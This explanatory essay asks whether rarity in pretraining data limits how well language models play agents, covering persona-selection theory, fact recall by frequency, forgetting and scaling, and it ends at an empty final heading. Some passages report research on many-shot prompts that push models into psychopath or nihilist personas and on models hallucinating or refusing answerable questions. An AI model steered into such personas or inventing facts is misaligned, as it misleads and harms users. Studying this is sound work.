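# Does Pretraining Frequency Limit How Competently a Language Model Can Play an Agent?

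## What it means for a language model to play an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge corpus of books, web pages, code and conversations. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no settled manner of its own. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

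An agent, here, is anything real or fictional that pursues goals by choosing actions. Much of the pretraining corpus records agents, such as a forum poster trying to win an argument, a detective in a novel looking for a poisoner, or an engineer hunting a bug. A model can predict an agent's next words more easily if it represents what that agent wants and knows. Researchers use the term "persona" for the representation a model learns of a particular character or kind of agent. Chat systems by default enact the persona of a helpful AI, known as the Assistant, but the same model will write as a pirate or a tax lawyer given a suitable prompt.

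Some agents appear throughout the corpus and others almost nowhere, so it is reasonable to suspect that a model will play the rare ones poorly. Rarity could limit how skilfully a model plays a competent saboteur or an AI far more capable than any person, but it offers this protection only if the suspicion is right.

### Inferring an author from a text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early argument that a text predictor can play agents at all. Andreas claims that a model predicting text sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that this representation then shapes what the model generates.

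In a toy experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small network on them without labels showing who wrote what. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an author of the first type, 33% with one of the second, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple readout of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote propositions of that type 89% of the time.

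The three types were equally common, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rarity. Andreas addresses rarity only through an example, a text that begins to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone in the corpus holds this view, but a model has to infer what else such a writer would believe in order to continue the text plausibly.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls the base model, together with the procedure that samples tokens from it, a simulator, and calls the characters it produces simulacra. Part of this vocabulary comes from "Simulators", an online essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published the year before. A simulacrum can behave as if it had goals, although the simulator has none. The paper adds that the model never commits to one character, and explains this with the game of twenty questions.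 A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never picked one. Similarly, the model holds a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new sentence narrows that range.

The forum post *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* objects that the word "simulator" leads people to picture one character running inside the machine, when the model only predicts what comes next. Its example is a news item that opens with the American senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. One OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the item coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. It presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers was responsible, or when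 the item was written, so its prediction of the next word reflected all the possible writers at once.

The post also argues that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. For example, a language model could assign a 1% probability at every step to a symbol that never occurs in the corpus, and produce anything at all once the symbol has appeared. It would predict real text only slightly worse than the same model without the symbol. But a 1,000-token passage that it generates would contain the symbol with probability 0.99996, and the text after the symbol need not resemble the corpus. The case is artificial, but it shows that a model can predict an agent's writing well and still be unable to carry on as that agent for a thousand steps. As for the word itself, commenters replied that janus had always meant a distribution over possible worlds, and the post's author agreed.

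The spread can be written down. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture over speakers. With a sum in place of their integral, the formula is:

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | c, z), summed over all z

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is a speaker with particular feelings, beliefs and goals. The factor p(z | c) is the probability that this speaker is talking, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker would say u next. A few demographic facts in a prompt fit many people, so p(z | c) stays spread over many possible speakers. A long life story or a sample of someone's own dialogue narrows it considerably.

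Kang and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open-weight models on dialogue from five collections. A model that matched the mixture of human speakers should predict human text about as well as its own output. The base models came close to this, but the post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human text much less well. This fits the view that post-training reduces many voices to one. However, these results are averages over ordinary conversation, and a model could do well on them while portraying unusual speakers badly.

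### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic offer an account of how training narrows the range of characters a model plays. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus. Post-training then refines its picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users of the finished product mainly interact with that persona. The researchers don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others.

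*The persona selection model* formally treats training as Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, which act as hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with a response. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the wording of a conversation can shift which version of the Assistant appears. After researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, it also answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Bayesian updating would explain results like this, because someone who uses those names probably lives in that century.

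Research on models' internals supports the same view. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and shifting the activity in that direction strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pretraining can still steer the fully post-trained model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of three open-weight models, concludes that the Assistant is an amalgam of many character archetypes. Marks and colleagues caution against reading too much into such evidence, because representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to find and interpret than ones that post-training built from scratch.

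The account allows post-training to teach new abilities, so it is weaker than its name may suggest. For example, no persona in the corpus knew the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call software tools, so the model has to learn both the syntax and the fact that the Assistant knows it. The account's proponents are also unsure how far it will hold as post-training grows. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the work, raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training will make AIs less persona-like.

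Marks and colleagues hold that a persona's intentions may be human-like while the underlying model's abilities limit how well the persona carries them out. They compare the model to a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C. Even if the novelist intends to write a brilliant chemist, the chemist will get the boiling point wrong.

### The frequency argument

Shanahan and colleagues remark in passing that a dialogue system plays a helpful, knowledgeable assistant well because "there are plenty of examples of such behaviour in the training set". Turned around, the remark becomes an argument for a limit:

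1. A model learns to play an agent competently from examples in its pretraining text.
2. For some agents, that text holds few examples or none.
3. So the model plays those agents badly.

The extreme case of the second premise is an artificial superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* starts from the observation that a base model has seen no examples of one and would have to extrapolate. The essay is about the goals the extrapolated agent would have, but the same lack of examples can serve as a premise about its skill. To cover finished assistants as well as base models, the argument also needs the premise that post-training adds little skill of its own, which the persona selection model does not provide.

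Much also depends on what counts as an example. Some text is *about* the agent and describes it from outside, as crime reports describe burglars. Some is written *by* the agent. Some exercises the agent's *skills*, whoever wrote it; a locksmith's manual, for example, teaches much of what a burglar needs to know. The amounts of these three kinds of text can differ enormously for the same agent, as some rough estimates show.

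| Agent | Text about it | Text by it | Text that exercises its skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believer in sentient rutabagas | Almost none | Almost none | Abundant: ordinary argument in English |
| A rogue AI | Abundant, mostly fiction | Very little | Mostly abundant: code, planning, persuasion |
| A superintelligence | Abundant, mostly fiction | None | Partly missing, since nobody has written at that level |
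| A storyteller in a language with little written literature | Little | Little | Little |

The argument is valid only if "examples" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is most believable for text that exercises skills. It is hard to see how a model could write good code in a language without training on that language or a similar one. But when people call an agent rare, they usually mean that text about it or by it is rare, and text that exercises the skills needed to play it may still be common. For example, the corpus contains almost no rutabaga believers, but any competent base model can probably write the pamphlet, because everything in it except the conclusion is common.

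*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers a more systematic reason to expect this kind of borrowing. It treats the corpus as the work of many agents who fall into groups with shared features. In its example, the *New York Times* and the BBC have similar styles and many beliefs in common. On this view, a model can learn most of the traits of an agent with only a handful of documents from better-documented agents in the same group, and needs the agent's own documents only to learn how it differs from them.

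Defenders of the frequency argument can still reply that a model may need examples of how an agent combines its skills, as well as examples of each skill. Someone who has read many chemistry texts and courtroom transcripts could still be a poor expert witness. Experiments are needed to measure how much competence a model loses when each skill is common in its pretraining data but the combination is rare.

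### Propensity and competence

A model's propensity to play an agent is how likely it is to enact that agent. When it does enact the agent, its competence is how well it does what the agent would do. An agent's rarity in the pretraining data affects the two differently, and the effect on propensity is easier to undo.

Take a type of agent with prior odds of one to a million, so that before reading any prompt the model gives all other agents together a million times as much weight. Now supply a prompt that is ten million times likelier to come from this agent than from the others. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio:

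(1 / 1,000,000) × 10,000,000 = 10

The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the rare agent, a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Seven independent sentences, each ten times likelier to come from this agent than from anyone else, would be enough to produce the ratio of ten million, because their ratios multiply.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the same rule in its logarithmic form, where the log of the new odds equals the log of the old odds plus the log of the ratio. They chose personas that chat models rarely show, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They filled the prompt with up to 128 sample answers in character, then asked the model whether it would make a new statement. As the samples accumulated, the share of in-character answers rose slowly, then sharply,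 then levelled off, as the rule predicts. On data held back from the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98.

Real prompts are less efficient than the worked example. In the fitted model, evidence from *N* samples grows more slowly than *N*. If it grew with the square root of *N*, for illustration, a prompt would need forty-nine sentences, which is still only a page or two, to do what seven do in the worked example.

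This experiment measured only propensity. Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that a capable enough model could follow accurately, and answering yes to a callous statement requires no skill. They also suggest that manipulating a model's internal activity cannot bring out a concept that the model does not represent at all.

In the mixture formula, competence is the success rate of the model's version of each agent. The model's overall success rate on a task is roughly the average of these rates, weighted by each agent's probability given the prompt. Suppose the model's version of a rare expert solves 80% of some set of problems and its version of everyone else solves 20%. Without a prompt, the expert has very little weight, and the model scores 20%. With the prompt above, it scores about 75%. Now suppose the model never learned the expert's skills, and its best imitation solves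 30%. The same prompt brings the score to 29%, and a perfect prompt would bring it to 30%.

Andreas discusses results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, models answered about 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts that would help with the questions, so the models could already have given the additional truthful answers without the professor prompt. The other 42% were still wrong with that prompt. Andreas attributes these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge and in their ability to relate facts to goals, though some may have occurred because the prompt didn't fully establish the professor as the speaker. Shanahan and colleagues give a clearer example of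 missing knowledge, in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup still names France as the champions, however knowledgeable it is asked to be.

Rarity could also harm competence if a model stored its knowledge separately for each character, because an obscure character would then have little to draw on. Two recent experiments suggest that this separation is weak. In one, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on 480 scenes containing facts that the character had no means of perceiving. The characters used these facts at a rate 72 percentage points above guessing, even though most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. Using such facts is itself a failure of competence, since playing an ignorant agent well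 requires leaving out what the agent doesn't know.

Zhang's hidden facts were in the prompt, but a research note from April 2026, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, looked at facts stored in the network itself. The researchers trained an open-weight model on events of 2025, and also on the statement that the persona Qwen3 has no knowledge after October 2024. A model playing Qwen3 faithfully would have declined to discuss those events. This model declined 5% or 6% of the time when prompts told it that it was Qwen3, and only 17% of the time when explicitly asked to role-play Qwen3.

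## How recall of facts depends on how often they appear

If all the characters a model plays draw on the same knowledge, none of them can recall a fact the model never stored. The effect of rarity is also easiest to study with facts, because anyone can check the answer to a factual question, and researchers can search the pretraining text for documents that contain it.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

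*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) set the baseline for later work. The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear only a few times. The researchers took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and searched 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text for relevant documents. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, and counted a document as relevant to the Dante question if it mentioned both Dante and Florence, the answer. This method is rough, because when the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

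Accuracy still rose steeply with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. For the rarest pairs, the number of documents that mentioned only one member of the pair, such as Dante without Florence, did not predict accuracy, so the two apparently need to appear together for the model to learn the fact. Within one corpus, a fact with a higher count also has a higher share, so these results can't show whether the absolute count or the share matters.

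People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about the facts that appear in the fewest pretraining documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

To test causation more directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that had few, because the first model had already failed most of them. The experiment therefore shows that relevant documents cause recall of common facts, but it is weaker evidence about rare facts, where there was little recall to lose. Developers can also use this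 effect deliberately by deleting hazardous material from the training data.

The researchers also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Across the BLOOM family, accuracy on these questions rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10^18 parameters, although the paper's introduction mentions 10^15. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the size of the largest open-weight models of 2026. But the BLOOM models span less than three orders of magnitude, and the estimate extrapolates over another four to seven. The line describes one family trained on one corpus well, but it is a weak basis for predicting what other models would need.

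Retrieval, which means finding relevant text and putting it in the prompt, worked much better than making the model larger. When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia passage that held the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. A keyword search program that chose three paragraphs by itself also improved accuracy at every frequency. It found the right text slightly less often for rare facts, so a mild effect of frequency remained.

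### Rare facts and rare words in small models

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship in OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. In every language tested, the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often, and this pattern emerged early in pretraining and grew stronger. *LMEnt* (2025) also found the relationship in a model with a billion parameters, but frequency alone did not determine which facts the model learned and which it later forgot. When a fact first appears in training may also matter, as may the variety of names that texts use for the same thing.

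*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models trained on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models covered four network designs, each at about 200 million and about 400 million parameters. The researchers measured a fact's frequency by counting the sentences that named both its subject and its object. To get a fact right, a model had to give the true statement a higher probability than versions with wrong answers. The researchers sorted the facts into frequency buckets and also split them at 1,024 occurrences.

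| Design | Under 1,024 occurrences: smaller, larger | 1,024 or more: smaller, larger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2%, 28.6% | 83.4%, 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1%, 32.7% | 88.7%, 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4%, 29.0% | 79.4%, 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8%, 30.5% | 82.2%, 81.4% |

Larger models are reliably better only at recalling rare facts, at least among models as small as those Christoph and colleagues tested. The larger version of each of the four designs scores 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher on rare facts, but in two of the designs it scores lower on common ones. This finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion that models perform similarly on common facts and differ notably on rare ones. In absolute terms, the gap between the best and worst models is larger on common facts (9.3 points) than on rare ones (6.5 points).

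The researchers also fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly after *x* occurrences of a fact:

p(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how much a model gains from additional occurrences. It was 0.120 for the larger Llama model and 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2. On this curve, the Llama model has an even chance of answering correctly after about 110 occurrences, and the GPT-2 model after about 840. The curve underestimates accuracy on the most common facts, so these counts are only illustrative, but they show how a modest difference between models can greatly change how many occurrences they need.

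*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) reports a comparable test on words. It covers 16 models from BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Half were trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. A typical item takes a sentence about a cat sleeping on a mat and another about a boat sailing on the sea, then swaps "cat" and "boat". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the original sentences than to the swapped ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

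Accuracy on meaning was 32 points lower for words seen once than for words seen more than 512 times in the models trained on less text, and 29 points lower in the others. Here the models differed most on rare words. Among those trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common.

Accuracy on grammar fell much less. In a test of subject-verb agreement, such as whether "strategist" goes with "analyzes" or "analyze", it fell by 13 and 8 points, even though the rarest forms never appeared in the training text. A model can learn agreement from thousands of other nouns and apply it to a new one, but it has to learn a word's meaning largely from the sentences that use it. Tokenization probably also helps, since it often splits a plural into a stem and a separate "s". Adding one training sentence that contained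 the rare word to the prompt raised accuracy on meaning by about 5 points for words seen fewer than eight times, but it lowered the grammar scores.

### How a network acquires and loses a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how a model learns individual facts. They resumed pretraining OLMo from saved versions and inserted passages about invented things, including a government of Mars led by Zorgon. As training continued, they tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage.

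That probability jumped shortly after each exposure and then fell while the model trained on other text. If the next exposure came soon enough, the new gain added to what remained of the old one. After enough exposures, the correct answer became probable enough for the model to produce it.

The decay followed a regular pattern. Let R be the share of the gain that the model still retains *t* steps after its peak. Then between two times t₁ and t₂:

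R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The constant *a* sets the speed of forgetting. Because the formula depends on the ratio of the two times, the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting slows down, but the line eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a *learnability threshold*, an interval between exposures beyond which knowledge of a fact never accumulates, however long training lasts.

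The threshold is a hypothesis, and the researchers expect it to vary with factors such as the number of related facts in the corpus. If the hypothesis is right, a fact's share of the corpus matters as well as its absolute count. Doubling the corpus while keeping the fact's share the same would double the number of exposures but bring them no closer together. However, Algayres and colleagues found that words with the same absolute count were learned better in a corpus of 100 million words than in a corpus a tenth that size, where they made up a larger share. The extra text presumably taught the models more about the contexts in which the rare words appeared. Extra text could also help models learn facts that connect to other facts, but it is less likely to help with an isolated date.

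Varied wording also helps. Chang and colleagues showed the model some passages ten times verbatim and others in ten different wordings. Varied wording nearly closed the gap between completing a sentence from the passage and completing a paraphrase of it. Verbatim repetition gave the larger immediate gain, but the model forgot faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods were about level. Midway through pretraining, the decay constant for exact sentences was 0.25 with verbatim repetition and 0.21 with varied wording. Late in pretraining this difference was smaller, and on questions that combined several sentences it had reversed. Still, ten independent mentions of a fact probably help more than one web page copied ten times.

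The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. Further pretraining did not increase the gain. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews one possible reason why the larger model gained more, which is that common patterns interfere with rare facts stored in the same neurons.

A network can also store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 10 million people, and calculated how many bits the networks had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, capacity was about 2 bits per parameter, and no network exceeded 2.3. With about 100 exposures, it was roughly 1 bit. Specifying one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so storing a founding date would take at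 least four or five parameters. Famous facts can appear far more than 1,000 times. One pass through a large web crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. But most facts in the long tail appear far fewer than 1,000 times, so a network will store them at less than 2 bits per parameter.

### Newer models of the same size

Models have become much better at reasoning without growing. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested whether they have also become better at storing rare facts, using 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a little-known bridge opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

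Newer models were not detectably better at recalling facts than older models of the same size. They gained 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error that included zero. Li calculates that the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had become more compact at the rate reported for general capability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size did improve by about 2 points a month.

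One weakness is that Li sorted questions into tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. Those models range from small to large, so the tiers partly build in the effect of size. However, scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, also showed almost no improvement at a given size, though only ten models had usable scores.

Developers have found ways to fit more reasoning skill into a network of a given size, but apparently not more obscure facts. Over time, smaller models may therefore become able to play agents whose abilities make them hard to play now, but possibly not agents who are hard to play because of the particular things they know.

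Larger models can nonetheless recall many rare facts. On the third of Li's tiers, accuracy ranges from near zero in models under a billion parameters to 97% in the largest open-weight ones. Li's questions differ from those of Kandpal and colleagues, but the result suggests that models can recall many moderately obscure facts with far fewer than 10^15 parameters. Li also cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

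### Not knowing and guessing

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make something up. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 2 both answered fewer questions correctly as the subjects became more obscure. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined more often, while Llama 2 gave more wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that scores accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tied for the best at the benchmark's launch in November 2025. Its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers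 to about half of all the questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions.

Accuracy has risen quickly since then. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis recorded 57% for GPT-5.5 and later 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 it removed the questions that had become too easy. On the resulting set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly. The developers of these models don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

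Guessing has not declined as much as recall has improved. Claude Fable 5.2, the model that knows the most, has a net score of 67 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is a little over half of those it fails to answer correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, so a model evidently doesn't need to know much to decline when it should.

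These questions cover specialist subjects, but nobody has counted how often the answers appear in the pretraining text. Li's most obscure tiers give a better idea of how rare a fact must now be before models usually fail to recall it. GPT-5.5 correctly answers 67% of the questions in the sixth tier. In the seventh, the best models correctly answer between 22% and 28%, and some of those answers are lucky guesses.

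A model can score poorly on facts it has learned. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's questions and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, a decline that Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals. Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts, but only if it has learned them. It raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, though the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier.

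### Playing a named specialist

Some agents are defined partly by particular facts. To portray a real scientist convincingly, for example, a model must know what that scientist has published and with whom. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists outside AI research. For full credit, a model had to name the scientist's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author.

Average recognition rose from 7% for scientists with fewer than 100 citations to 59% for those with at least 10,000. But citation measures explained only about 35% of the variation. Scientists associated with a very popular software tool, or with their own Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86% regardless of citations. Those with common East Asian names had a recognition rate of 23%, compared with 45% for those with distinctive names. Li's explanation is that a model needs many texts connecting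 a name to a fact, and citations are a poor proxy for how many such texts exist. When several people share a name, the connection between that name and facts about any one of them is less clear.

Models recall more about prominent subjects than obscure ones, but the improvement is larger for some facts than others. For obscure institutions and places, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Similarly, a model could recall a scientist's best-known theory but not where she did her doctorate.

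A capable model playing a little-cited networking researcher can draw on what other people have written about networks, so it will probably explain congestion control well. It will probably also get her own papers wrong, and it may invent some. Between 37% and 47% of answers to Li's questions about founding years were wrong, compared with under 1% for questions about capitals, because any plausible year can look like a correct answer.

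Putting her CV and a few of her papers in the prompt would fix most of this, for the same reason that retrieval helped with trivia. Prompts help less when the expertise itself is rare. Badhe and colleagues describe a study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt listed the relevant symptoms and signs. A model without that knowledge would also need the literature on one of those diseases in its prompt to play a specialist in it, and for some diseases there is very little to retrieve.

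## Why larger models learn rarer tasks

Playing an agent takes skills as well as facts. Larger models recall rarer facts than smaller ones do, and the same appears to be true of skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of many sizes on mixtures of common and rare tasks. In their simplest experiments, the larger networks learned rare tasks that the smaller ones failed to learn even when trained ten times longer. They attribute this to competition between tasks in small networks, where training on common tasks erases what the network has just learned about rare ones.

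### What more data cannot fix

Their argument starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss (the average error of its predictions) from its size and its training data:

loss = L₀ + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the error that remains for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B are constants, and Huang and colleagues use exponents of α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51. With unlimited data, the last term shrinks to zero, but the middle term stays, because only a larger model can reduce it.

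Suppose a developer divides a fixed computing budget for the larger model between parameters and data to minimize loss. With these exponents, the data term is 0.90 times the size term, so the total avoidable loss is 1.90 × A / P^α. A smaller model with unlimited data has only the size term, but that term is larger because P is smaller. By this rough calculation, the two models have equal loss when the larger one has about four times as many parameters. Beyond that ratio, the smaller model can't match the larger one's loss with any amount of data.

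Huang and colleagues call this argument phenomenological, because the formula describes a trend in past training runs and may not hold as the amount of data grows without limit. The formula also covers only the average loss, so it implies that a small model predicts some of the text worse than a large one does, but not that this text is the rare part.

### Which features a network keeps

To find out what small networks miss, the researchers built a much simpler setting. A network receives random inputs from a mixture of tasks, and each task requires it to reproduce certain features of the input. The input passes through a layer of N units, where N is the network's width, so the network can preserve at most N features.

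Each feature has a utility:

u = π × λ

Here π is the task's frequency, meaning its share of the training examples. The weight λ is the error the network makes on that task if it drops the feature. Dropping a feature therefore raises the average error by exactly its utility, so a network of width N has the lowest average error when it keeps the N features with the highest utilities.

In an example with two tasks, one common and one rare, the *j*th feature of each task has a weight of 1/*j*². If the common task has a frequency of 0.99, its features have utilities of 0.99, 0.2475, 0.11 and so on, down to 0.0122 for the ninth and 0.0099 for the tenth. The rare task has a frequency of 0.01, so its first feature has a utility of 0.01. That feature ranks tenth overall, so a network of width 9 learns nothing about the rare task.

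If the rare task's frequency rises to 0.04 and the common one's falls to 0.96, the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.04, just above the 0.0384 of the common task's fifth, so it becomes the fifth feature kept. Making the task four times as frequent halves the width it needs. Frequency and width are therefore substitutes, and Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a skill may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

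A network can also learn part of a rare task. In the first version of the example, the rare task's second feature ranks twenty-first, so networks with widths from 10 to 20 keep only the task's first feature. These networks would do the task badly, because that feature carries only about 61% of the task's total weight.

When the researchers trained networks on 32 such tasks, the errors closely matched the rule's predictions. When they extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the error on tasks that did not fit stayed near that of a network that always guesses the average. Even the small networks could represent any one of these tasks. They failed on some because they were trained on the mixture, so later training on a missing task could still teach it to a small model.

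The order in which networks learn tasks depends on complexity as well as frequency. A complex task spreads its weight over many features, each with low utility. When Huang and colleagues made the rarest tasks the most complex as well, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. The networks could learn the third feature of the rarest task before the later features of a more common, simpler one, because a simple task has little weight beyond its first few features. Playing a capable agent well is presumably a complex task, so rarity would make it harder to learn than an equally rare isolated fact.

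No two tasks in these experiments share a feature, but skills in real text overlap a great deal. The same mathematics covers shared features, because a shared feature's utility is the sum of its utilities in each task. If the rare task's first feature were also the common task's third, its utility would be 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12, and a network of width 3 would keep it. The experiments did not test this case, but it applies to most rare agents. A model can learn to argue, plan and write code from common text, so only the features that set the agent apart have a low utility.

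### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule describes the end result of training, but it doesn't explain how a network can learn a task when thousands of other examples separate each example of that task from the next.

The smallest case is a network with one neuron and two unrelated tasks. An example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task turns it back. If η is the size of a training step, the share of the rare task's progress that survives G common examples is about:

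(1 − 2η)^G

With η = 0.01, about 82% of what the neuron learned about the rare task survives 10 common examples, 13% survives 100, and practically nothing survives 1,000, so the neuron starts from scratch each time the rare task returns. When Huang and colleagues added a second neuron, each neuron specialised in one task. The single neuron's forgetting is more severe than what Chang and colleagues measured in a language model, where forgetting slowed with time, presumably because a language model has many more places to store what it learns.

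Width also makes the common tasks interfere less with learning rarer ones. Training changes a network only in response to error, so a task that the network has nearly mastered produces only small updates. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of the common tasks' combined update is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining error. If that error falls by a factor of 100, the limit on the update falls by a factor of 10. A wide network can master the common tasks and still have capacity for others, while in a narrow network the common tasks always have some error left, so their updates keep affecting every neuron.

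A rare feature survives this pull if its utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature in the network. In the example with frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, the least useful common feature in a network of width 9 is the common task's ninth, with a utility of 0.0122. The rare feature has a utility of only 0.01, so it can't displace the ninth feature and fades after each appearance. At width 10, the least useful common feature would be the tenth, with a utility of 0.0099, so the network keeps the rare feature instead.

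The researchers tested retention by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Wide networks kept much of what they learned from each batch and built on it, while narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supports the link between forgetting and spare capacity, using models trained on one language, English or Spanish, and then on the other. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. But penalising changes in a model's predictions on its original pretraining data removed most of the forgetting without adding parameters, and helped much more than size did. A small model's tendency to lose rare skills therefore depends partly on the training method.

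### Tests on language models

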